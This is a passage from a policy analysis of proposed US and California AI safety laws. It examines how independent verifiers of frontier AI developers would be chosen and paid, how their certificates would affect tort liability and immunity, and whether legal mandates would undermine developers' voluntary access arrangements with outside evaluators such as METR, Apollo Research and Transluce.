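The most direct way to remove the hypothetical IVO's $6 million incentive is to stop the developer from choosing its IVO. If the government assigned IVOs at random from a pool of five, each would have a one in five chance of getting the next contract, regardless of what it wrote in its last report. Developers would pay into a common fund, which would pay the IVOs at fixed rates.

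A 2013 study by Esther Duflo and three other economists, which Stein and colleagues cite, provides good evidence for this combination from the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. Because the researchers made all the changes together, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of random assignment. Rechecking a pollution reading is also much easier than rechecking a trial with 134 novices.

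If there are only a few IVOs, ruling out those that lack the right expertise or have a conflict of interest might leave two firms in the draw. That would still be better than letting the developer choose. Congress would probably have to amend the FRONTIER Act to allow a draw, because the bill requires developers to retain an IVO themselves.

Pooling fees and assigning verifiers to companies would also give the licensing office more influence over IVOs. An Under Secretary who chose each company's verifier could send a lenient one to a company allied with the administration. A public lottery and a published scale of fees would reduce this danger, though the Under Secretary could still threaten an IVO's licence.

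Publication makes pressure from industry or political leaders harder to hide. State attorneys general can object to what a developer redacts from a published assessment, but the Under Secretary decides whether the redaction stays. Letting the IVO publish its own short conclusion on the day it submits the report would be safer.

The bill does more to expose overly harsh decisions by the Secretary than overly lenient ones. The Secretary must send Congress every emergency order within three days and publish the final ones, but does not have to explain ignoring an IVO's warning. State attorneys general can sign up to receive those warnings, so someone outside the administration might know about them.

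A fixed term would make dismissing the Under Secretary more awkward, especially if the Secretary had to give Congress reasons, but it would not prevent dismissal. In June 2025, Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before the member's five-year term ended. Stronger protection could face a constitutional challenge, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Congress could not shield the single head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal by the president.

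The Government Accountability Office is better protected because only Congress can remove its head, who serves a 15-year term. The office's yearly report on IVOs would also recommend ways to protect their independence. The first report would be due a year after the bill became law, possibly a year before any developer had to hire an IVO.

The bill does not ask the office to look for political interference in licensing or in the handling of warnings. Congress could require the yearly report to cover this. A committee could also request such a review at any time, but the party in control might not want one if its own administration were under suspicion.

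## What a certificate would do to liability

Suppose a verifier certifies that the invented developer kept to its framework, and the developer's model later helps someone commit a serious crime. If the victims sue, a court will have to decide how far the certificate protects the developer, and whether the victims can also sue the verifier or the government office that licensed it.

### One lawsuit under different rules

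In this invented case, a man with no scientific training uses the model to make a toxin and releases it at a railway station, seriously injuring 80 people. One of them, a commuter, sues the developer for $2 million in medical costs and lost earnings. The commuter claims the developer was negligent, meaning it took less care than a reasonable developer would have. The rival company treats a model as dangerous if more than 10% of novices succeed, and a developer using that threshold would have put stronger filters on a model that scored 27%. The developer replies that its own threshold was 30% and that a licensed verifier certified that it had followed its framework.

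A real victim would also have to prove that stronger filters would have stopped the attack, which could be difficult. Assume that the commuter can. The jury thinks it 60% likely that the developer was negligent, or 55% likely if it hears about the certificate. In an ordinary civil case the plaintiff wins if negligence is more likely than not, so the outcome depends on which rule the legislature has chosen:

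| Legal effect of the certificate | What the commuter must show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | That negligence is more likely than not; the jury never hears about the certificate | Wins, at 60% |
| Evidence of care | The same, but the jury weighs the certificate | Wins, at 55% |
| Weak presumption of care | Some evidence of negligence, and then the same | Wins, at 55% |
| Strong presumption of care | Clear and convincing evidence of negligence | Loses |
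| Full safe harbor | Intentional misconduct | Loses |
| Preemption by federal law | That the developer broke a federal requirement | Loses |

California's legislature considered three of these rules for one bill, SB 813. It started with a full safe harbor in 2025, replaced that with a weak presumption, and in 2026 passed a law that treats an audit as evidence.

### Evidence and presumptions

Without a special rule, an American court would probably treat the certificate as evidence. Following a safety standard counts in a defendant's favour but doesn't prove that the defendant was careful. In a 1932 case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but a federal appeals court held the owners responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The hypothetical developer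 has a weaker excuse than the tug owners, since it wrote the standard itself.

The enacted SB 813 mostly restates this ordinary rule. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified by the state is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The clause refers only to the fact of the audit, though a court would presumably let both sides discuss the result too. The legislature added the clause late, among the amendments listed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). It may apply to few audits at first, because the state has until January 2028 to publish its criteria.

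A presumption of due care would probably have added very little, although it sounds stronger. Under amendments that the bill's author accepted in April 2025, a court would have presumed that a developer took due care if its model held a certificate when the injury happened. The plaintiff could have overcome this presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The commuter has to produce evidence of negligence anyway to get the case to a jury, and the rival's 10% threshold and an expert witness would probably be enough for both purposes.

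A legislature that wanted the presumption to matter would have to raise the standard of proof, for example to "clear and convincing" evidence. That standard has no official percentage, but it requires a claim to be highly probable, and 55% is well short of that.

### Safe harbors

Under the first version of SB 813, private bodies chosen by the state's Attorney General would have certified AI models and applications. A certificate would have been a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct, so the commuter would have lost early in the case, even with emails showing that the developer's staff thought the filters were too weak.

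The defence also covered other companies that used a certified product. The Senate committee's analysis gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in the certified AI driving its cars but puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not have held either the company or the developer liable. The April 2025 amendments limited the protection to developers.

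After the attacks of 11 September 2001, companies that made security products feared that victims of a future attack would sue them if a product failed. Congress passed a more elaborate safe harbor, the SAFETY Act, in 2002. It lets the Department of Homeland Security give such a product one of two main levels of protection, which apply only to claims arising from terrorism.

Designation, the lower level, limits the seller's liability to the amount of insurance that the Department of Homeland Security requires, rules out punitive damages, and reduces a victim's award by what the victim receives from other sources, according to the department's *Benefits To Your Company*. If a law gave the invented developer similar protection and required $50 million of insurance, the 80 victims would share $50 million instead of the $160 million they had lost. The commuter would get $625,000 of the $2 million,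 possibly minus whatever a health insurer had paid.

The higher level is certification, which gives the seller the government contractor defence. The Supreme Court recognised that defence in 1988 for companies that build military equipment to the government's specifications, as American City & County's *Anti-Terrorism Contractors Get Liability Relief* explains. Under the SAFETY Act, the defence applies automatically unless the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct when submitting information to the department, so the commuter would probably get nothing.

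To certify a product, the department must find that it will perform as intended and is safe to use. A finding that an AI developer followed its own framework establishes neither, so Congress would be giving the same liability protection for a much less informative certificate.

Courts have had little experience with the Act. Its protections were still untested 13 years after it passed, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OSAI Issues Guidance on the Government Contractor Defense for Certified Anti-Terror Technologies* (2015). After a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, the casino company MGM Resorts argued that the Act protected it because its security contractor held a certification. MGM settled with the victims for about $800 million before a court ruled on that argument.

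### When federal approval blocks a lawsuit

Federal law can override state law, including the tort law the commuter relies on. Whether a federal agency's approval has this effect depends on what Congress wrote and what the agency approved. The Supreme Court reached opposite results in two cases about medical products.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst during an operation on Charles Riegel's heart. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter after a detailed safety review, and Medtronic could not change the design or the label without the agency's permission. Federal law forbids states to impose requirements on medical devices that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Supreme Court held that a jury's verdict against an approved design would be such a requirement, so Riegel could not sue over it. He could still have sued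 over a breach of the FDA's own requirements.

Diana Levine lost part of an arm after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug, and she sued the manufacturer. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court let her keep her damages. Congress had not barred states from setting their own requirements for prescription drugs, and the manufacturer could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA's permission.

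The Court extended *Riegel* in June 2026, in *Monsanto v. Durnell*. It held 7–2 that a man could not sue under state law over the lack of a cancer warning on the weedkiller Roundup, because the Environmental Protection Agency had approved the label without one (Hjelmaas, 2026, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). Federal law required Monsanto to use the approved label. The law firm Dechert (2026) expects the reasoning to apply to other products governed by laws with similar clauses, such as cosmetics and non-prescription drugs.

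The hypothetical developer's certificate is much more like the label in *Wyeth*. No official chose the 30% threshold, and no law stops the developer from lowering it. An earlier case, *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), further weakens the developer's position. It concerned a pacemaker that reached the market because it was substantially equivalent to an older device. The FDA spent an average of 20 hours on that kind of review, compared with 1,200 for the kind in *Riegel*. The Court allowed the lawsuit, partly because the agency had checked the pacemaker for equivalence, not safety. Similarly, a verifier that checks adherence compares a developer's conduct with its safety framework without deciding whether the framework is good enough.

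A government standard could have a stronger effect. If Congress required every developer to use a threshold of exactly 15% and barred states from requiring anything different, the commuter could not argue for 10%. If 15% were only a maximum, the developer could still choose 10%, and its case for preemption would be much weaker.

### Developers under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act gives developers no safe harbor and no presumption of care. A favourable audit or IVO report would be evidence, and a jury could decide how much weight to give it. Paying a civil penalty would not protect a developer from its victims' claims either.

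A developer might still argue preemption, citing the bill's ban on new state requirements about transparency. The U.S. Supreme Court has held that duties under state tort law count as state requirements. If the commuter argued that the developer should have warned the public about the 27%, the developer could reply that a duty to warn would be a new transparency requirement.

The argument would probably fail. The U.S. House of Representatives bill also preserves "generally applicable laws" that don't target AI developers, and the law of negligence applies to everybody. The commuter's main claim is about weak filters, not transparency. The argument would be more likely to succeed against a state law written specifically to let victims sue AI developers for violating their frameworks.

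### Immunity for the verifier

The bill gives licensed verifiers far more protection. An IVO would be immune from "all claims for loss" that result from a catastrophic risk of a model it assessed, as long as it had a licence at the time. The commuter could not sue the IVO for approving the 30% threshold, however careless its work was.

Without this clause, the IVO could be liable to victims, because courts sometimes hold a certifier responsible to people who never paid for the certificate. In 1969 a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* because the magazine had given the shoes its seal of approval. An IVO that earned $3 million a year from the developer would need 53 years of that income to pay the station's 80 victims. Few firms would take the job on those terms, and insurers might refuse to cover it.

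The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The bill borrows its definition from a 2005 law that protects makers of vaccines and medicines in public health emergencies. All of these must be true:

- The IVO acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose.
- It knew that it had no legal or factual justification.
- It disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit.

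The victim must prove this by clear and convincing evidence in federal court. Suppose the IVO repeated the novice test and got 45%, then deliberately left the result out of its report to keep the developer as a client. With the right documents, the commuter could probably prove the wrongful purpose and the lack of justification, but the risk would be much harder to prove. A 45% success rate on one laboratory task doesn't show that the model was highly likely to do more harm than good, so even a dishonest IVO might escape liability.

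The commuter would also struggle to get the documents, because the bill allows no discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, until the IVO has had a chance to seek dismissal and the court has ruled on any such request. The commuter would therefore need convincing details about the IVO's motives before seeing its emails. An IVO that followed its legal duties and the Under Secretary's recommendations could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

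A shop at the station that lost a year's income could not sue the IVO, even if the IVO had lied, because the exception covers only death and injury. An IVO could also be safer from lawsuits after a large attack than after a small one, because the immunity may not apply to smaller disasters. If the attack had injured only 40 people, too few to meet the bill's definition of a catastrophic risk, they could argue that no such risk had materialised and sue the IVO for ordinary negligence.

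The annual auditor, which checks adherence, gets no immunity unless it also holds an IVO licence and has assessed the model in that role. A finding about dates and access logs is less likely to lead to a claim over a catastrophe, so this gap matters less than it seems, but a small firm might not want to rely on the lower risk.

Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, praised the bill for creating verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes", but they would be accountable to the Under Secretary, who could revoke their licences, and hardly at all to the people they had failed to protect. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly making misrepresentations but sets no fine for doing so, although lying to the federal government can be a crime under other laws. The FRONTIER Act also lacks a government compensation fund like the one that came with the 2005 law for people injured by the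 products that law covers.

Congress could protect verifiers without going this far by leaving them liable for gross negligence (extreme carelessness) and capping damages at the insurance they must carry. An IVO with $20 million of cover would then have an insurer checking its methods, and the station's victims would have $250,000 each on top of whatever they won from the developer.

### Suing the government

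The commuter might also blame the Under Secretary for licensing a poor verifier. The United States can't be sued without its consent. In the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, Congress consented to many lawsuits over the negligence of federal employees, but not to lawsuits over their use of discretion.

This exception usually protects officials who certify things. In 1973 a fire started in the lavatory of a Boeing 707, and more than 120 people died. The airline and the victims' families argued that the government had been negligent in certifying the 707, since its waste bin did not meet the fire safety rules. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled against them unanimously. The aviation agency had chosen to leave most of the checking to manufacturers and to inspect only samples of their work. Congress did not want judges to use lawsuits to second-guess such decisions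 about how to use limited staff.

The Under Secretary would also be exercising discretion when judging whether an IVO's plan was good enough or choosing which of its reports to recheck. The Secretary of Commerce "may" suspend a dangerous model, so failing to suspend one would be discretionary too. The 1946 Act also excludes claims based on misrepresentation, so it would be hard to sue the government over a certificate that turned out to be wrong.

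The protection does not apply where the official had no choice. In 1979 a two-month-old boy, Kevan Berkovitz, caught polio from an oral vaccine. His family claimed that one federal agency had licensed the vaccine without first getting test data that its rules required, and that another had approved the release of a batch that failed the safety standards. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Court unanimously let the case continue because an employee who must follow a specific rule has no discretion to ignore it.

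The FRONTIER Act would create some rules of this kind. For example, every applicant for a licence would have to submit its staff's qualifications. If the office licensed an IVO that had submitted none, the commuter could rely on *Berkovitz*. The bill also says the Under Secretary "shall review" each incident report from a developer. If a report had described the attacker's earlier attempts and nobody had opened it, the commuter would have another plausible claim. Both claims would still need a basis in state law, because the 1946 Act makes the government liable only where a private person would be.

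This gives an agency an awkward reason to write vague rules for itself. A rule that every licence application "must include the results of three trial assessments" is easier for applicants to follow than one requiring "adequate evidence of competence", but it also gives victims a definite basis for suing. That added liability seems acceptable, because the government can avoid it by following its own rules.

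### When the finding is bad

An unfavourable finding could greatly help victims. Suppose that in March the IVO told the developer that 30% was too lenient and recommended 10%. The developer kept 30% for its current model, and the attack happened in June. The commuter could use the report to show that the developer knew about the danger and had a remedy available, and a jury might add punitive damages.

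The commuter could start with the redacted report on the developer's website. The FRONTIER Act exempts the full version from public records requests to the government, but it doesn't stop a court from ordering the developer to produce its own copy, which the developer must keep for at least five years. Congress has barred NIST's reports on building failures from being used as evidence in lawsuits for damages, but the bill contains no such rule for these reports.

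The developer might object that the report is hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered to prove that it is true. The commuter could answer that the report shows what the developer had been told, whether or not the IVO was right. The commuter would probably need an expert to testify to prove that 30% was too lenient. CAISI's own findings might be easier to use, because federal courts generally accept factual findings from an official investigation unless there is reason to distrust them.

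A finding that the developer broke its framework could also matter because many states treat breaking a safety law as negligence in itself, if the law was meant to prevent the kind of harm that happened. The FRONTIER Act would legally require large developers to comply with their frameworks, so a broken promise about filters might be enough to prove negligence. The engineer's nine days of early use would not help the commuter, though, because that use had nothing to do with the attack.

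California's SB 813 doesn't create liability "solely for failure to comply with a standard" under the new law, though the failure could still be considered alongside other evidence.

### Would a safe harbor make developers safer?

The best argument for a safe harbor is that it gives developers a reason to volunteer for checks. Under the 2025 version of SB 813, the standards would have been voluntary, and developers would have received legal protection as a reward for meeting them, as Sen. McNerney's office explained when he introduced the bill. That year Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed a similar bargain, in which developers that opted into private certification would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. This protection would be narrower than SB 813's original defence, but the commuter would still lose the lawsuit because the attacker was a customer.

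Rewarding developers with liability protection makes sense only if they would otherwise not take part in the checks. The *SAFETY Act Fact Sheet* (2012), from the Government Technology & Services Coalition, includes a useful test among the Act's criteria, which is whether there is a "substantial likelihood" that the seller won't deploy the technology without protection. Frontier developers already sell their models without such protection. And if the law makes the checks compulsory, as the FRONTIER Act would for large developers, no reward is needed to get them to take part.

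The main objection is that a certified developer would have less reason to exceed the standard. Suppose a stronger filter costs $3 million a year and cuts the annual chance of an attack like the one at the station from 5% to 1%. If the developer expects to pay the victims' full $160 million, the filter saves it an average of $6.4 million a year and is worth buying. The filter would cost more than it saves if liability were limited to $50 million, which reduces the savings to $2 million, or if a full safe harbor eliminated them.

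The Senate committee made this argument against SB 813, warning that certified developers would have little economic reason to keep looking for new dangers. It also worried about competition between certifiers. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier itself. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet also opposed the bill, despite the protection it offered their members. They objected to its unclear terms and to the lack of industry involvement in setting the standards.

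Supporters can reply that lawsuits aren't the only reason to be careful, because a developer whose model helped injure 80 people would also lose customers and probably its certificate. They can also point out that liability works badly for the worst disasters. Even a company worth $500 billion could pay at most 5% of the $10 trillion in losses from the epidemic that killed a million people, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it much too little reason to prevent the epidemic, with or without a safe harbor. That is a good argument for government standards, but it doesn't justify removing liability for the smaller attacks, where the threat does work. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, drew almost the opposite conclusion in 2024 and proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become much worse.

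A safe harbor based on a certificate of adherence would also protect the wrong company. Victims could not sue the invented developer, because it kept its lenient promise, even though its model is more dangerous than the rival's. They could still sue the rival, because it broke a strict promise.

Treating the certificate as evidence avoids this, because the jury can also hear about the rival's threshold. It also gives an honest developer some credit for following its framework. If legislators want to offer more, they could rule out punitive damages for a developer that followed a framework its verifier had judged adequate, provided the developer hid nothing from the verifier. The commuter could still recover the full $2 million.

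Some politicians are moving towards more protection for developers, but a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue them. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the draft came out in October, on the same day as Senator Cantwell's framework.

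## Whether a mandate would end voluntary access

Neither CAISI nor AISI can punish a developer for what it finds in a model the developer has voluntarily shared. If an institute could fine a developer, or pass evidence to someone who could, the developer's lawyers might want to review every answer first, and the institute would then get very little beyond what the law required.

This worry seems to be why H.R. 9363 bars the use of shared information to regulate a company, and why OpenAI asked in 2024 for limits on how the Commerce Department could use compulsory reports.

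The objection is strongest for help that no statute could list. Suppose AISI repeats the invented developer's novice test, and the developer's engineers notice that the novices are using the model badly. They suggest better instructions, which raise the success rate from 27% to 45%. A law can require a company to hand over its access logs, but it can't easily require an engineer to volunteer a suggestion that makes the company's model look more dangerous.

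### When sharing pays

Suppose a developer gains 2 units from sharing a piece of information with an institute, in free expert testing and goodwill, and loses 20 if someone later uses the information against it. If the chance of that is *p*, sharing is worth 2 − 20*p*. At a 5% chance sharing is worth 1, so the developer shares, but at 20% it is worth −2, so the developer withholds. The developer breaks even at 10%, so even a mild mandate could end the sharing if it raised the developer's estimate of the chance from below 10% to above it.

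A bar on regulatory use lowers the estimate. Say the 20% consists of a 12% chance that a regulator uses the information, a 5% chance that a private plaintiff does and a 3% chance that it leaks. If the developer fully trusts the bar, the 12% drops out, and at the remaining 8% sharing is worth 0.4. But if the bar is drafted so vaguely that the developer thinks a court would uphold it only half the time, the total is 14% and the developer still withholds.

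A legal minimum works differently because it applies to companies that would never have volunteered. In a hypothetical case, five developers each hold ten pieces of information that an institute would like. Four have clean records and, while sharing is voluntary, put the chance that their information will be misused at 5%. The fifth knows that its logs record an engineer using a model before the promised test finished, so it puts the chance at 30% and shares nothing. A law then makes it compulsory to share four of the ten pieces, including the logs and raw test results, which leads the developers with clean records to raise their estimate to 20%.

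| Arrangement | Pieces from each developer with a clean record | Pieces from the developer with the lapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary sharing | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Legal minimum, no protection for anything else | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Legal minimum, with a trusted use bar on anything else | 10 | 4 | 44 |

The last row assumes that the bar lowers the four clean developers to 8%, and that the fifth still volunteers nothing because it fears lawsuits and publicity.

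In this example, the mandate without protection halves the information the institute gets, as opponents of the mandate fear. But it also produces the logs that show the lapse, which voluntary sharing never would. The institute would be worse off if it mainly wants to learn how AI models behave, but probably better off if it wants to verify which developers kept their promises.

The ban on using what developers volunteer has to exclude material they are required to provide, or the verifier could not use the logs for anything. It also has to cover only the copies the institute received, or a developer could protect itself from an investigation by volunteering the damaging documents first.

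### What developers have given without compulsion

Developers share a considerable amount voluntarily. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI reported working with the American and British institutes and giving outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

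Voluntary access has also failed without any mandate to blame, as when AISI lost early access for 17 days in the autumn of 2026.

The most ambitious voluntary arrangements began that autumn, when developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some is commercially sensitive or useful to attackers. It therefore lets evaluators see the material and publish reasoned conclusions.

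*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives the main terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It can't veto a report, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. But for its October assessment of AI research at Anthropic, METR had to let the company redact anything that wasn't public.

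Anthropic also brought in the consulting firm Accenture and pays for its work. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access on 12 September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. These are much narrower. METR, for instance, starts with a single training run, although it is OpenAI's largest of its kind so far, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Two of the evaluators have published detailed terms, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They compare with METR's terms at Anthropic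 as follows:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts |
| What the company can remove from a report | Information in narrow, preset categories | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
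| What the evaluator can disclose about the limits | Whether it thinks redactions were justified | How redactions affected its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and the effect |

Two further rules would limit what Apollo and Transluce could publish about adherence. If an employee told Apollo that an engineer had used a model before its promised test finished, Apollo could publish this only after OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, though Apollo could say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so a finding about an unreleased model might have to wait until the release. However, OpenAI's board safety committee will get Transluce's full report.

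Employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance can approach Apollo, but Apollo must then involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objecting that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

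Apollo was complaining by early December. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's scope as "one part of one model's training", and that OpenAI called his account a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Nightingale researchers thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding.

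Both companies gave outsiders access in the autumn of 2026, just after the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers and while Congress was considering mandates of its own. This timing is evidence against the simplest version of the objection, which is that the threat of legal consequences makes developers refuse access.

Defenders of voluntary access have two good answers. The evaluators are nonprofits and private firms that can't fine anyone, so we can infer little from the new access about how companies would treat a regulator. The companies may also have granted access to make legislation seem unnecessary, in which case they could grant less once a law passed.

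### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

Some officials can already demand safety documents. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that later in October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

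Keeping test results from an institute such as CAISI therefore protects a developer less than it may seem, because the developer may have to give them to the FTC anyway. If the chance of that is 15% whether or not it shares them with CAISI, the 15% shouldn't affect its decision. Only the extra risk from sharing matters, and if that is 5%, sharing is still worthwhile.

But subpoenas can discourage people from writing things down, which is worse than discouraging them from sharing. Suppose the invented developer's biologists circulate a memo warning that 27% is too close to 30%. The FTC could ask for the memo, so next time the biologists might raise such a concern in a meeting without minutes. H.R. 9363's use bar wouldn't help, since the memo never went to the center. A duty to keep records would preserve dates and results, but it couldn't make people record their doubts.

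Both companies let in embedded evaluators after the investigation had begun. The investigation evidently didn't make them refuse outside scrutiny altogether, though it may have made them more careful about what the evaluators could see or publish.

### Aviation, banking and cybersecurity

Aviation provides the best evidence that candid reporting can coexist with a powerful regulator. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a hill while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's crew.

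The FAA started a national reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of an unintentional violation another way, it normally waives the penalty for a pilot who reported it within ten days. NASA receives around 100,000 reports a year, and the FAA keeps all its ordinary powers of inspection and enforcement.

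Removing names works much less well when there are only about five large developers, because anyone who follows the industry could probably guess which one had run a trial with 134 novices. The waiver is easier to copy. Congress could waive the FRONTIER Act's fines for a lapse like the engineer's if it was unintentional and the developer reported it within ten days of discovering it. Developers would then have a reason to report lapses that the verifier might otherwise miss.

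Bank supervision relies much more on compulsion. American examiners can see a bank's records without its consent, and some work full time inside the largest banks. Their findings are mostly confidential, and a bank that gives them legally privileged documents can still withhold those documents from everyone else. Banks have kept talking to examiners under these rules, but they don't always volunteer important information. A Senate subcommittee found in 2013 that JPMorgan Chase had omitted data about a risky trading portfolio from routine reports to its supervisor. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion. The examiners were entitled to the data but were slow to press for it.

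Confidentiality also keeps problems hidden from the public. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings that its depositors knew nothing about. A framework verifier with similar secrecy rules might get franker answers from developers, but the public would not learn which of them had broken their promises.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 tested whether a bar on regulatory use is enough to make companies share information. It protected companies from lawsuits for sharing technical signs of an attack with the government, and exempted the information from public records requests. It also barred governments from using the information to regulate a company's "lawful activities". The House Science Committee's text of H.R. 9363 leaves out the word "lawful", so its bar on regulatory use could be broader.

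The Homeland Security Department's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of attack indicators shared through the government's automated system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. One cause was that a major federal contributor stopped taking part, which had nothing to do with companies' fear of regulators. The drop therefore doesn't show that bars on regulators' use of shared information fail, but it does show that legal protection can't keep a sharing scheme going by itself, since companies also need to get something useful back.

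Voluntary reporting of actual attacks was also incomplete. When the FBI got into the systems of the ransomware gang Hive, it found that only about a fifth of the gang's victims had reported the attacks to law enforcement.

In 2022 Congress combined a reporting mandate with protection for companies that comply. It passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, under rules that a federal agency would write. Regulators generally can't use a report to take action against the company that sent it. But if a company doesn't report and the agency has to subpoena the information, the agency can pass it to regulators or prosecutors.

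In the earlier calculation, this rule makes silence risky. If the chance of misuse after reporting is 5%, reporting is still worth 1. If a silent company has a 40% chance of a subpoena that leads to the same loss of 20, silence is worth −8. Even if the chance of misuse were 20%, reporting would be worth −2 and would still be the better choice. For AI, Congress could protect developers that disclose a lapse on time but not those that hide one.

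### Access that a company can withdraw

Supporters of a mandate reply that voluntary access is a weak basis for verification even when it is generous. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic published its terms, and METR has since publicly criticised the company's risk report. But Anthropic can still revoke METR's authority. The company compares METR's researchers to the examiners who work inside big banks, but banks can't remove their examiners.

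A company also decides who else may see the evidence. In November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic may well be right that disclosure could speed up other developers, but the committee has no way to check that claim.

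An evaluator that hopes for further access also has a reason to soften its criticism. Transluce says it and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment for early 2027, though they have not settled the details. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and has promised to publish the limits on its work, which should reduce that pressure. Still, a legal right would protect a harsh evaluator's access better than any promise of openness.

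A mandate might still end the voluntary help. But that help is less secure than the objection assumes, so a country that avoids a mandate in order to keep it might lose it anyway.

### Separating the tester from the enforcer

Governments can reduce the conflict by giving voluntary testing and mandatory verification to different bodies, as with NASA and the FAA. CAISI or AISI would continue to get access to models by agreement and would not share what it learned with regulators. A separate verifier would have the power to demand a short list of records, such as logs, raw test results and the dates of decisions. The hypothetical developer's engineers could then help AISI improve its instructions without helping the body that could fine their employer.

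Developers have to find the separation convincing. H.R. 9363 and the FRONTIER Act would put the voluntary center and the licensing office in the same department, under the Commerce Secretary, whereas NASA is entirely separate from the FAA. A developer that watched the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic might doubt that separation within one department would survive a serious disagreement with the administration.

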